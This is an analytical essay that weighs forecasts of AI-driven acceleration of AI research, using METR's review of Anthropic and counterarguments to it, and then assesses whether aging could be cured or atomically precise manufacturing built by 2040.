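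METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's index consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. The company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some of the growth rates METR saw had risen again recently, and the index has at times understated gains in real-world usefulness.

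The measured acceleration also depends on models that the public can't test. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that the public releases alone could still be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, in an otherwise unchanged trend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

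Part of the claim will be testable if Anthropic releases the models, because Epoch AI can then score them independently. Those scores would help show whether Anthropic tunes its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to other people's, a suspicion that Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised about Mythos Preview.

The causes of the acceleration will be harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its report of about 100 pages. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the full explanation would be a "roadmap" for others. He said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

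In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The one known gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts is therefore that the public one made the acceleration look smaller, which is some evidence against the idea that the company is exaggerating it to impress investors.

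### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Before METR's study, the leading alternative explanation was bigger models. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times larger. A company can bring progress forward by building a larger model, but it can't keep making models five times larger every few months. If METR is right about training computation, bigger models don't explain the year as a whole.

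Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, observes that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for experiments. He had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but has since become less comfortable with it. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli expects experiments to have mattered about as much as AI's contribution to the work.

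It is still fair to credit AI with some of this effect, since by Tadepalli's account the company would have bought the extra chips because AI made its researchers more productive. But this doesn't help a forecast much. A company also needs chips for training and for customers, so it can't keep raising the share it uses for experiments. To the extent that the extra chips caused the acceleration, it should fade unless the supply of chips grows faster too.

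His second objection is to Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with the latest model. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, but some outside calculations, including Tadepalli's own explainer, relied on numbers of that size. In Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold speed-up of each researcher is enough to speed up overall progress 1.6-fold. Tadepalli no longer finds the sevenfold figure credible, because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, than give up frontier AI.

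His conversion fits a simple rule, under which making every researcher k times as fast is worth as much as having k² times as many researchers. Speed is worth more than numbers because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's work and wait for one another. Under this rule, a company whose researchers became seven times as fast could dismiss 98% of them and still make progress at the original rate, because the speedup is worth as much as having 49 times as many researchers.

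OpenAI asked its researchers about trades of this kind. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, losing 40% of the staff is a fair trade if those who remain work √(1/0.6), or about 1.3, times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, that speedup adds only 10–12% to overall progress.

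The survey's baseline is GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025 and was already a useful assistant, so the survey leaves out the help researchers were getting from AI by then. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 at the start of 2026. The total help from AI is therefore larger than 1.3. But this doesn't support attributing METR's acceleration to AI, because that acceleration is measured from October 2025, and GPT-5.2 is close to the right baseline for it.

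A better reply is that the survey answers may be no more reliable than the Slack polls. People may have reasons unrelated to output for not wanting to lose 40% of their colleagues. The implied speed-up also depends on the square rule. If doubling the staff were as good as doubling everyone's speed, the same answer would imply a speed-up of 1.67. Anthropic's unreleased models may also help its researchers more than OpenAI's models help theirs.

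There is good reason to distrust any self-report of how much AI speeds up work. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a spring 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on their own projects, with AI allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. Today's agents are far more capable, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but people may be no better at judging how much time a tool has saved them. In May 2026, METR criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

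Output is easier to count than saved time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR tries to infer the actual gain from the eightfold rise, in a note that other METR staff dispute. If programmers used to spend half their time on other work, and every line of code still needed as much of that work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. For code to rise eightfold from that starting point, each line must now take less of the other work. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried.

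His calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. One commenter on Kwa's post describes a company that now tests many more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. If AI has made code so easy to produce that people write more of it for less valuable purposes, that alone explains the eightfold rise.

Tadepalli's alternative also falls short of the measured acceleration. If experimental computing power multiplies the pace of progress by 1.24 and AI's help multiplies it by 1.12, together they multiply it by about 1.4. That is below METR's confidence interval for the benchmark measurement, though within the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR wouldn't find surprising. Reaching 1.9 would require either more help from AI than the OpenAI survey implies, which Tadepalli expects, or another cause, such as a few good ideas that happened to arrive in the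 same year. The true uplift per researcher is probably well above 1.3 and well below 12, and AI may well account for only about half of the acceleration. In that case, AI would have made Anthropic's progress about 1.45 times as fast, compared with the 1.7 assumed in the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI were already the main driver of progress, the company with the best internal models should be pulling away from its competitors. Tadepalli argues that the opposite has happened. Many people, himself included, had stopped counting Google DeepMind as a leading laboratory in 2026, partly because they believed OpenAI and Anthropic had better models for research. Then Google's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon did very well on benchmarks. Google's own measurements of research automation also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic.

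The comeback is weaker evidence than it seems, because an acceleration of this size builds a lead slowly. Suppose Anthropic moves at 1.7 times the old pace and Google at 1.2 times. After six months, Anthropic has gained only about three months of old-pace progress on Google, which Google could make up with one good training run or more chips. Tadepalli accepts that Google's internal models may still be behind. The comeback does count against the idea that self-improvement has already put the leader too far ahead for competitors to catch.

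OpenAI's data are similarly mixed. Its agents' success rates on research tasks lasting several hours at least roughly doubled between March and October 2026, but Naam's estimate of their time horizon gives little sign of a feedback loop. No outside group has published a study of OpenAI or Google DeepMind comparable to METR's, so the evidence that a company's overall progress has doubled in speed comes from Anthropic alone. If the cause is general, the other two companies, which have similar tools, should show the same pattern within a year or so.

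People still run the research, even at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. The growth condition describes a world in which AI does all the research, so METR's measurements of how much AI assistants help people don't measure r.

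METR looked for signs of what would happen then and saw no significant shortage of ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders know least about the part of METR's evidence most relevant to r.

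### From AI research to other work

Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR's findings are only about automating AI research, while skeptics of early superintelligence mostly doubt the next step, from a SAR to a TED-AI that matches top experts in nearly every field. They think that step will take data AI companies don't have. An AI researcher can try a new training method and get a score within hours or days. Nobody can score a legal strategy, a diplomatic proposal or a plan for a new factory that quickly, and much of what experts in those fields know isn't written down.

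METR's estimate of 1.9 covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how the acceleration carries over to broader, vaguer work. Someone who expected AI to become superb at AI research and then stall therefore has no reason to change their mind because of this estimate.

Supporters of a quick transition can reply, without relying on METR, that today's models need far more examples than people do, and that reducing this need is itself a problem in AI research. A lawyer becomes an expert after seeing a few thousand cases at most, so there may already be enough data for a machine that learns as efficiently. A SAR would be better placed than anyone to build such a machine. The AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI also allows three months of preparation and concerns remote jobs, which leave plenty of records.

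This is plausible, but it assumes that the skill is missing because AIs learn badly from experience rather than because they have too little of it. Better learning methods can't shorten the wait for results. If a SAR arrives in 2028, it could get results from six successive rounds of two-year projects before the end of 2040, but from only one round of ten-year projects. It could also run many projects in parallel and learn from old records, which would help in fields that keep good records of their failures.

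The objection is very strong against a forecast of TED-AI by the end of 2027, because a system that first becomes superhuman at AI research during that year would have months at most to master everything else. It is much weaker against a forecast for 2040. An extra five years to collect data and learn from practice would make the AI Futures Project's dates too early but still leave most of the 2030s. Some kinds of judgment may depend on feedback so slow or rare that even a decade isn't enough, and curing aging and resolving philosophical disputes, two of the three feats, look more exposed to that risk than ordinary office work does.

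### Thorstad's argument against the singularity

In 2022, before anyone had measured AI's effect on AI research, Thorstad argued that the long acceleration predicted by the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need correspondingly strong evidence. He gave several reasons to expect growth to slow. Ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and physical limits such as energy eventually constrain growth. Large increases in computing power have also tended to bring much smaller increases in performance.

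The fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself refute self-improvement. One of Thorstad's main examples is the chip industry, which by 2014 needed 18 times as many researchers to double the density of chips as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only a little over four times. That is about five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, which gives an r of about five, far above the threshold for acceleration. The true r for research alone is lower, because the industry also spent ever more on its factories. Progress didn't accelerate because chips don't design chips unaided, and S grew only as fast as companies could hire and pay engineers. Thorstad's argument requires difficulty to rise faster than research effort. That may be true for the whole economy, where the formula that Jones and Tonetti use has an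 r of only one third.

Thorstad's point about performance depends on the scale used to measure it. As he would expect, AI systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by a roughly constant number of points a year as effective compute multiplies, while the same systems' time horizons rise exponentially. Nobody knows which of these is closer to a natural unit of intelligence. But METR found its acceleration on a points scale, where progress had previously looked linear, so the choice of an exponential measure can't explain it.

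Thorstad's case is strongest on bottlenecks, where METR's evidence is thinnest. Computing power for experiments is the kind of input he has in mind, and a finding that no shortage is visible for the next 12 months is weak evidence about an acceleration that has to continue for many doublings. A year of faster progress would also fit both his view and its rival. As AI takes over work that people used to do, research effort rises and progress speeds up, whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The two values lead to different outcomes only once AI does nearly all the work, because any further speedup then has to come from the software improving itself.

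The events of 2026 have weakened Thorstad's complaint about missing evidence, because AI is probably speeding up AI research at one leading company. But they haven't shown that the acceleration will last, which the singularity hypothesis requires. A forecaster who shares his doubt that it will last should expect software progress to slow after AI takes over the research, and should assign a much lower probability to superintelligence arriving within a year or two of a SAR. She should lower her forecast for 2040 by less, because even at r = 0.8 an automated laboratory that started in 2028 would have improved its software about a thousandfold by then.

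## Whether aging could be cured by 2040

Better software can't make mice or people age faster, so waiting for results limits progress toward a cure for aging much more than it limits AI research. Even a superintelligence that knew exactly which experiments to run would have to run them.

### What a cure would have to change

An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years, a pattern close to the one that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825:

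yearly risk at age x ≈ yearly risk at 30 × 2^((x − 30)/8)

By this rule, a 70-year-old is 32 (2⁵) times as likely to die within a year as a 30-year-old. The rule also shows why medicine can't cure aging one disease at a time. Drugs that halved the risk of death at every age would cancel only one doubling, and so add at most about eight years to the average life.

Slowing aging means lengthening the time it takes for a person's risk of death to double, for example from eight years to 16. An old patient would decline more slowly but keep the damage she already had. Rejuvenation repairs the damage, so a 70-year-old's risk of death falls to that of a younger person, and then usually starts climbing again. People reach longevity escape velocity when new treatments add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The theorist Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase in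 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). People who reach it might still be aging, and would survive only if the next treatment kept arriving in time. The standard for curing aging is that old patients have roughly the health and death rates of young adults, which requires rejuvenation that doctors can repeat.

Most researchers describe the damage with a list called the hallmarks of aging. *Beyond hallmarks of aging* (2025) sets out the nine that Carlos López-Otín and colleagues published in 2013. DNA becomes unstable, the protective ends of chromosomes wear down, and the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses shift. Cells also stop clearing misfolded proteins, sense nutrients less accurately, and get less energy from their mitochondria. Some cells stop dividing but do not die, stem cells run out, and signals between cells go wrong.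 *Molecular Morbidity Score* recounts that the same team added failures in the cell's recycling system, chronic inflammation and disturbed gut bacteria in 2023.

According to *Reprogramming*, a 2021 review, a hallmark of aging must appear in normal aging, speed up aging when experimenters make it worse, and slow aging when they improve it. If the list of hallmarks is right, a cure would have to reverse most of these processes in every vital organ, because rejuvenating the heart would do little for someone whose brain is still 90 years old.

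The list of hallmarks may not be right. *Targeting the “hallmarks of aging” to slow aging and treat age-related disease* questions how far the hallmarks cause aging. A drug that improves memory in old mice, for instance, might improve it just as much in young ones, in which case its effect is not evidence about aging. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (2026) goes further, calling the choice of hallmarks arbitrary and subjective and saying it has too much influence over which research gets funded. A superintelligence might start with a better theory than the hallmarks, but it would still have to do some basic science on the causes of aging before it could work on treatments.

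### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known argument that machines could do this quickly is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would design experiments and direct laboratories as well as analyze data. He predicts that they would make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

Amodei claims that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks more talent would produce at least ten times as many. The same few researchers tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another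 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time.

Amodei concedes a good deal to skeptics. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months or more, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. Biological data are noisy, and the body is so complicated that isolating one cause is hard. Some facts can't be worked out by logic, so some rounds of experiment are unavoidable. He is therefore very skeptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year.

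This evidence makes a tenfold speed-up plausible, although scientists who make several great discoveries may owe some of them to the money and students that the first one brought. The argument's weaker step is assuming that human biologists would cure aging within a century, since compressing that century's progress helps only if it includes a cure.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* reports Amodei's argument that AI could double the human lifespan to 150, much as life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. He adds that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by up to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He says people who live to 150 might reach escape velocity, though there is no guarantee that biology allows it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called a doubling within five to ten years "not at all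 crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. Ray Kurzweil told the *Guardian* in 2024 that he expected escape velocity in the early 2030s.

Demographers have good reason to distrust the trend. Most of the 20th century's gain came from saving children and young adults. An American who reached 65 could expect about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 in 2000, which is far from a doubling. No one on record has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, 2002) found that life expectancy in the leading country had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, repeatedly passing supposed limits. Even that is only a quarter of the pace escape velocity requires.

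Jay Olshansky and colleagues, in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will reach 100 in this century, unless someone finds a way to slow aging itself. A superintelligence would be trying to do that, so their forecast doesn't contradict Amodei's, but the slowdown means that the trend he cites is not a reason to believe the attempt would succeed.

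### Trials and the wait for deaths

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
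| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the last column gives a 6–7% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 gets through Phase 3. With the laboratory work included, development can take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

A well-funded superintelligence could overcome the failure rate by testing many drugs at once. If each drug has a 6.5% chance of success and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 97% (1 − 0.935⁵⁰). But drugs based on the same mistaken theory of aging would all fail, and the AI would learn of the mistake only when the trial results came in.

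Amodei thinks the trials themselves could be much shorter. He argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. COVID vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he suggests about a year per drug as a realistic target. But aging drugs are harder to test quickly. COVID was spreading so fast that the vaccine trials had enough infections to count within months, while the full effects of aging take much longer to appear.

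His point about large effects is still right, and it matters more for aging than for most diseases. Suppose a trial follows two groups of 1,000 people aged 70, whose risk of death starts at 2% a year. Under Gompertz's rule, about 118 of the untreated group die within five years. A drug that halves the speed of aging reduces that to about 106, a difference that chance could easily produce. Researchers would need about 11,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. A treatment that gives 70-year-olds the death rate of 30-year-olds reduces the deaths to about four, which would be obvious without statistical analysis, so a true cure would be much easier to confirm than a modest anti-aging drug.

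Five years of low death rates wouldn't show how long the effect lasts, whether a second treatment works as well as the first, or whether patients develop cancer 15 years later. Regulators also tolerate less risk in healthy 70-year-olds than in dying patients, which gives them a reason to ask for longer trials.

### Whether a biomarker or a simulation could replace the wait

Amodei accepts that researchers need a faster way to test ideas about aging, because it "plays out over decades". He hopes for better animal and cell models, and perhaps simulations. The most developed shortcut is the aging clock, a formula that estimates a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA, proteins in the blood or similar measurements. If a drug reliably lowered that estimate, researchers could detect the change within weeks.

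But aging clocks are built from data on people who haven't had the treatment. Among them, a high reading goes with a high risk of death, but a drug may lower the reading without lowering the risk. This happened with heart drugs in the 1980s. Cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats died more often. A large trial then found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths.

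Doctors accept lower blood pressure as evidence that a drug prevents strokes because trials have shown that drugs which lower it also prevent strokes. For doctors to trust an aging clock in the same way, it would have to predict the benefits of treatments that lengthen people's lives by slowing or reversing aging, and no such treatment exists yet. So testing the first real cure will probably mean waiting to see whether it reduces deaths, or at least heart attacks and dementia, before tests of later cures can rely on a clock. Tests in mice could provide a partial check sooner, since mice live only two or three years, but many drugs that work in mice fail in people.

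Simulation has a similar problem. A superintelligence could learn far more than anyone has so far from decades of medical records on how untreated people age, but those records don't show what happens 20 years after doctors reset the cells of a human heart. Although a simulation might well predict this correctly, cautious patients would want to see the prediction tested.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

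As of October 2026, the FDA hadn't approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Takeda tested it in trials with nearly 3,000 patients, in which about 70% had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The company expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

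Rentosertib has a better claim to the title and is more relevant to aging. AI chose its target, a protein that nobody had linked to scarring of the lungs, and helped design the molecule. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that after 12 weeks on the highest dose, patients with a fatal lung disease could breathe out 98 milliliters more on average. The company plans to give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for a year. The first patient started in September 2026, and the trial's leader expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions". Insilico Medicine also says that patients' biological age fell on six aging clocks. That is encouraging, but a drug that relieves a serious disease of old age might lower the readings simply because the patients are less ill.

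Bilodeau reports that AI drugs across the industry have done better than traditional ones in Phase 1, but that the advantage may not last in later phases. A drug that Verge Genomics found with AI for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early trial. These results are consistent with AI having become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at identifying which biological process to change, which is the scarcer skill for aging. None of these drugs came from a superintelligence, but they show how long the steps after design take.

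Partial reprogramming comes closer to rejuvenation. Cells contain genes that can return them to an embryo-like state, and researchers hope that switching on three of these genes, OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4, for a limited time will make old cells younger without erasing their cell type. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that if the genes stay on too long, a nerve cell may lose its identity as a nerve cell or turn cancerous.

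In the most striking animal result, Carolina Cano Macip and colleagues (2024) used the three genes to double the remaining lifespan of very old mice. Untreated mice lived only about nine more weeks on average, so total lifespan rose by about 7%. Life Biosciences (2024) reported that its version of the therapy, ER-100, reduced vision loss in monkeys with an optic nerve injury.

The first human patient received ER-100 in 2026, as *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported in June. On 8 October, Life Biosciences (2026) announced results for three people with glaucoma, eight weeks after an injection into the eye. None had a serious side effect, and two did better on a test of their field of vision. The trial has no placebo group, and scores on such tests vary from one visit to the next, so the improvement may not be real. Even if it is, treating the whole body would be riskier and harder. The company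 chose the eye partly because any harm should stay there, and treating every organ would mean delivering the genes to trillions of cells and getting the dose right in nearly all of them.

Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 bears more directly on Amodei's argument because it concerned a possible new biological tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and picked out 20 genes for closer study. Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed a repeating pattern, similar to CRISPR, in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists then did the laboratory work. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, and geneticist Aaron Engelhart points out in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking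 controversy* that the results don't demonstrate gene editing.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same system for four years and had found its key feature more than a year earlier. His team had also discussed the findings with Claude, so he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replies in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists can't access them.

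Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic or Mestre is right. If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found in a day something that had taken specialists years, which supports Amodei's view that there are discoveries to be made by anyone clever enough to notice them. If Mestre's suspicion is correct, the episode is little evidence that Claude discovered anything. In both cases the AI sped up the search, which was already fast compared with the rest of the work.

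### What could be known by the end of 2040

A rough timeline shows how much depends on when superintelligence arrives. On the fast schedule, each attempt at a cure takes one year of laboratory and animal work, then one year of human trials, the figure Amodei suggests. If an attempt fails, another begins. On the ordinary schedule, an attempt takes 11 years: three of laboratory and animal work, one for Phase 1, two for Phase 2, four for Phase 3 and one for review.

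| Superintelligence arrives | Schedule | First patients treated | Longest follow-up by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | Fast, first attempt works | Start of 2031 | 10 years |
| Start of 2030 | Fast, third attempt works | Start of 2035 | 6 years |
| Start of 2030 | Ordinary, first attempt works | Start of 2033 | 8 years for a few volunteers, 5 for Phase 3 patients |
| Start of 2036 | Fast, first attempt works | Start of 2037 | 4 years |
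| Start of 2036 | Fast, third attempt works | Start of 2041 | None |
| Start of 2036 | Ordinary | Start of 2039 | 2 years for a few volunteers |

If the machine arrives in 2030 and trials are fast, two batches of treatments can fail and the third can still produce six years of results by 2040. With a thousand treated patients, that is long enough to show that 70-year-olds are dying at the rate of young adults. On the ordinary schedule, a demonstration by 2040 is possible only if a treatment in the first batch works, and a one-year delay would push approval past the deadline.

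If superintelligence arrives in 2036, a cure by 2040 would require the first or second attempt to succeed on the fast schedule. On the ordinary schedule, Phase 2 would still be running at the end of 2040. Only the Phase 1 volunteers would have two years of follow-up. Among 50 untreated people aged 70, only about two would die in that time, so even if all 50 volunteers were alive, it would prove very little. The other evidence would be old mice that had become young, some promising results from aging clocks and a theory that explained both.

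The slow steps matter much less on the capability reading, which allows a machine 20 years to deliver the cure. Twenty years is enough for one ordinary program, with nine years to spare, or for ten fast attempts in a row. The main doubts are then whether the body can be repaired faster than it wears out, and whether a machine could learn how to repair it in so few rounds of experiment.

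## Whether atomically precise manufacturing could be built by 2040

Waiting for results should delay atomically precise manufacturing much less than a cure for aging, because a chemist can learn within hours whether a bond has formed, while a doctor may need years to learn whether a treatment works. The bigger doubt is whether such manufacturing is possible at all, and nobody has made even a small version of the factory its proponents imagine. In that factory, tiny machines would carry small molecules to chosen positions and press them into place, one after another, until they had built a solid object to an exact design.

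### How it differs from chips, chemistry and cells

Chip factories project patterns of light onto coated silicon and etch away what the pattern exposes, which controls the shapes of parts but not the positions of single atoms. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review by the US National Academies, gives the example of a transistor part 40 nanometers long that could vary by a few nanometers, or more than ten atoms, and still work. Some newer equipment is described as "atomic" but has the same limit. 3DPrint.com's *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes a machine that lays down extremely thin films exactly where researchers want them, but the operator does not choose where each atom bonds.

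Chemists control bonds but mostly rely on random motion to bring molecules together. They can prevent unwanted reactions by covering a reactive site with a removable atom or group. Randall (2007), in *Working Group Proceedings Nanotechnology Roadmap*, also recommends this technique for building with atoms.

Living cells are the closest existing thing to atomically precise manufacturing. A ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order a gene specifies. In bacteria it adds roughly 20 a second and makes about one mistake in several thousand. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022) therefore counts the ribosome as an existing example of "core" atomically precise manufacturing. But a ribosome makes only chains of amino acids, which then fold in water. It can't make a block of diamond or a computer, so it is weak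 evidence that any machine could build such things atom by atom.

### Drexler's case in *Nanosystems*

In 1981, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building with molecular machines, and he published his full technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992). His machines would be made of very stiff, diamond-like materials and work in a vacuum. Each would hold a reactive fragment on the end of a tool and push it against the product until a bond formed.

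Heat makes every small arm tremble, so Drexler had to show that the arm would still hit its target. In a simple version of the calculation,

chance of missing sideways by more than d = exp(−s × d² / 2kT)

where s is the arm's stiffness, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Take d as 0.15 nanometers, about the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter misses by that much less than twice in a trillion attempts. If the stiffness is only one newton per meter, it misses about once in 15. Drexler's preference for diamond over soft materials such as protein follows from this, and cooling the machine helps in the same way.

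Drexler's argument about speed also depends on size. An arm one ten-millionth as long as a factory robot's, with its tip moving at the same speed, makes ten million times as many strokes a second. A machine of a billion atoms that placed a million atoms a second would make its own mass in under 17 minutes. Snodin points out that an atomic force microscope weighs at least a tenth of a gram and moves atoms of about 10⁻²³ grams, so it would have to place some 10²² atoms to match its own mass. Drexler claims that a complete factory could produce its own mass in three hours or less, for $1 a kilogram or less. The factory would pass small parts to larger machines, which would join them into bigger ones.

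Even his factory would misplace some atoms. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one error per trillion placements would leave 50 billion of them out of place. Anyone judging whether this feat had been achieved would have to accept a small rate of defects, and designers would have to make products that tolerate them.

These calculations use standard physics. They support the claim that a finished machine could work if its reactions behave as Drexler expects, but they don't show how to build the first one without already having such machines.

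### The exchange with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that Drexler's machines were impossible. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, he wrote that placing every atom "would require magic fingers". A reaction involves many neighboring atoms, and Smalley thought a machine would need a finger to control each of them. The fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not detach.

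In his 2003 exchange with Smalley, reproduced in *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes have no such fingers and that his machines wouldn't need them either. The machines would position whole reactive molecules and leave the rest to ordinary chemistry. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley then agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he objected that enzymes need water, which rules out many of the materials engineers want. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water.

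Drexler won the argument about fat fingers, since a ribosome builds precisely without fingers. Settling the sticky-finger problem required experiments, and neither he nor Smalley had the data. Smalley's broader point, that a reaction depends on all the atoms around it and not only on where someone pushes, has held up well.

### The 2006 review

Congress asked the National Academies whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves, was feasible for manufacturing. The Academies' committee found it feasible for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. But simple self-assembly can't correct errors, so as the number of parts grows, the share of products without a serious fault eventually falls to nearly zero.

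The committee also considered factories like Drexler's and found that the arguments for them used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It concluded that no one could reliably predict such systems' eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency, and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. It compared the proposals to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. The comparison fairly reflects the committee's uncertainty, because engineers have built space rockets but have not built a space elevator.

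The National Research Council observed that the theoretical arguments for atomically precise manufacturing weren't yet a research plan. It neither endorsed nor rejected Drexler, though it is sometimes cited as having done one or the other. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of proponents, says the first known attempt to describe a full development path to a working factory came out only in 2025.

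### What laboratories have built

IBM researchers first arranged single atoms in 1989, using a scanning tunneling microscope, which moves a fine tip over a surface and measures the tiny electric current between them. Many early structures were made of weakly held atoms that stayed in place only near absolute zero. Later groups removed chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon and placed single phosphorus atoms in the gaps. Building with strong bonds is harder, partly because researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged.

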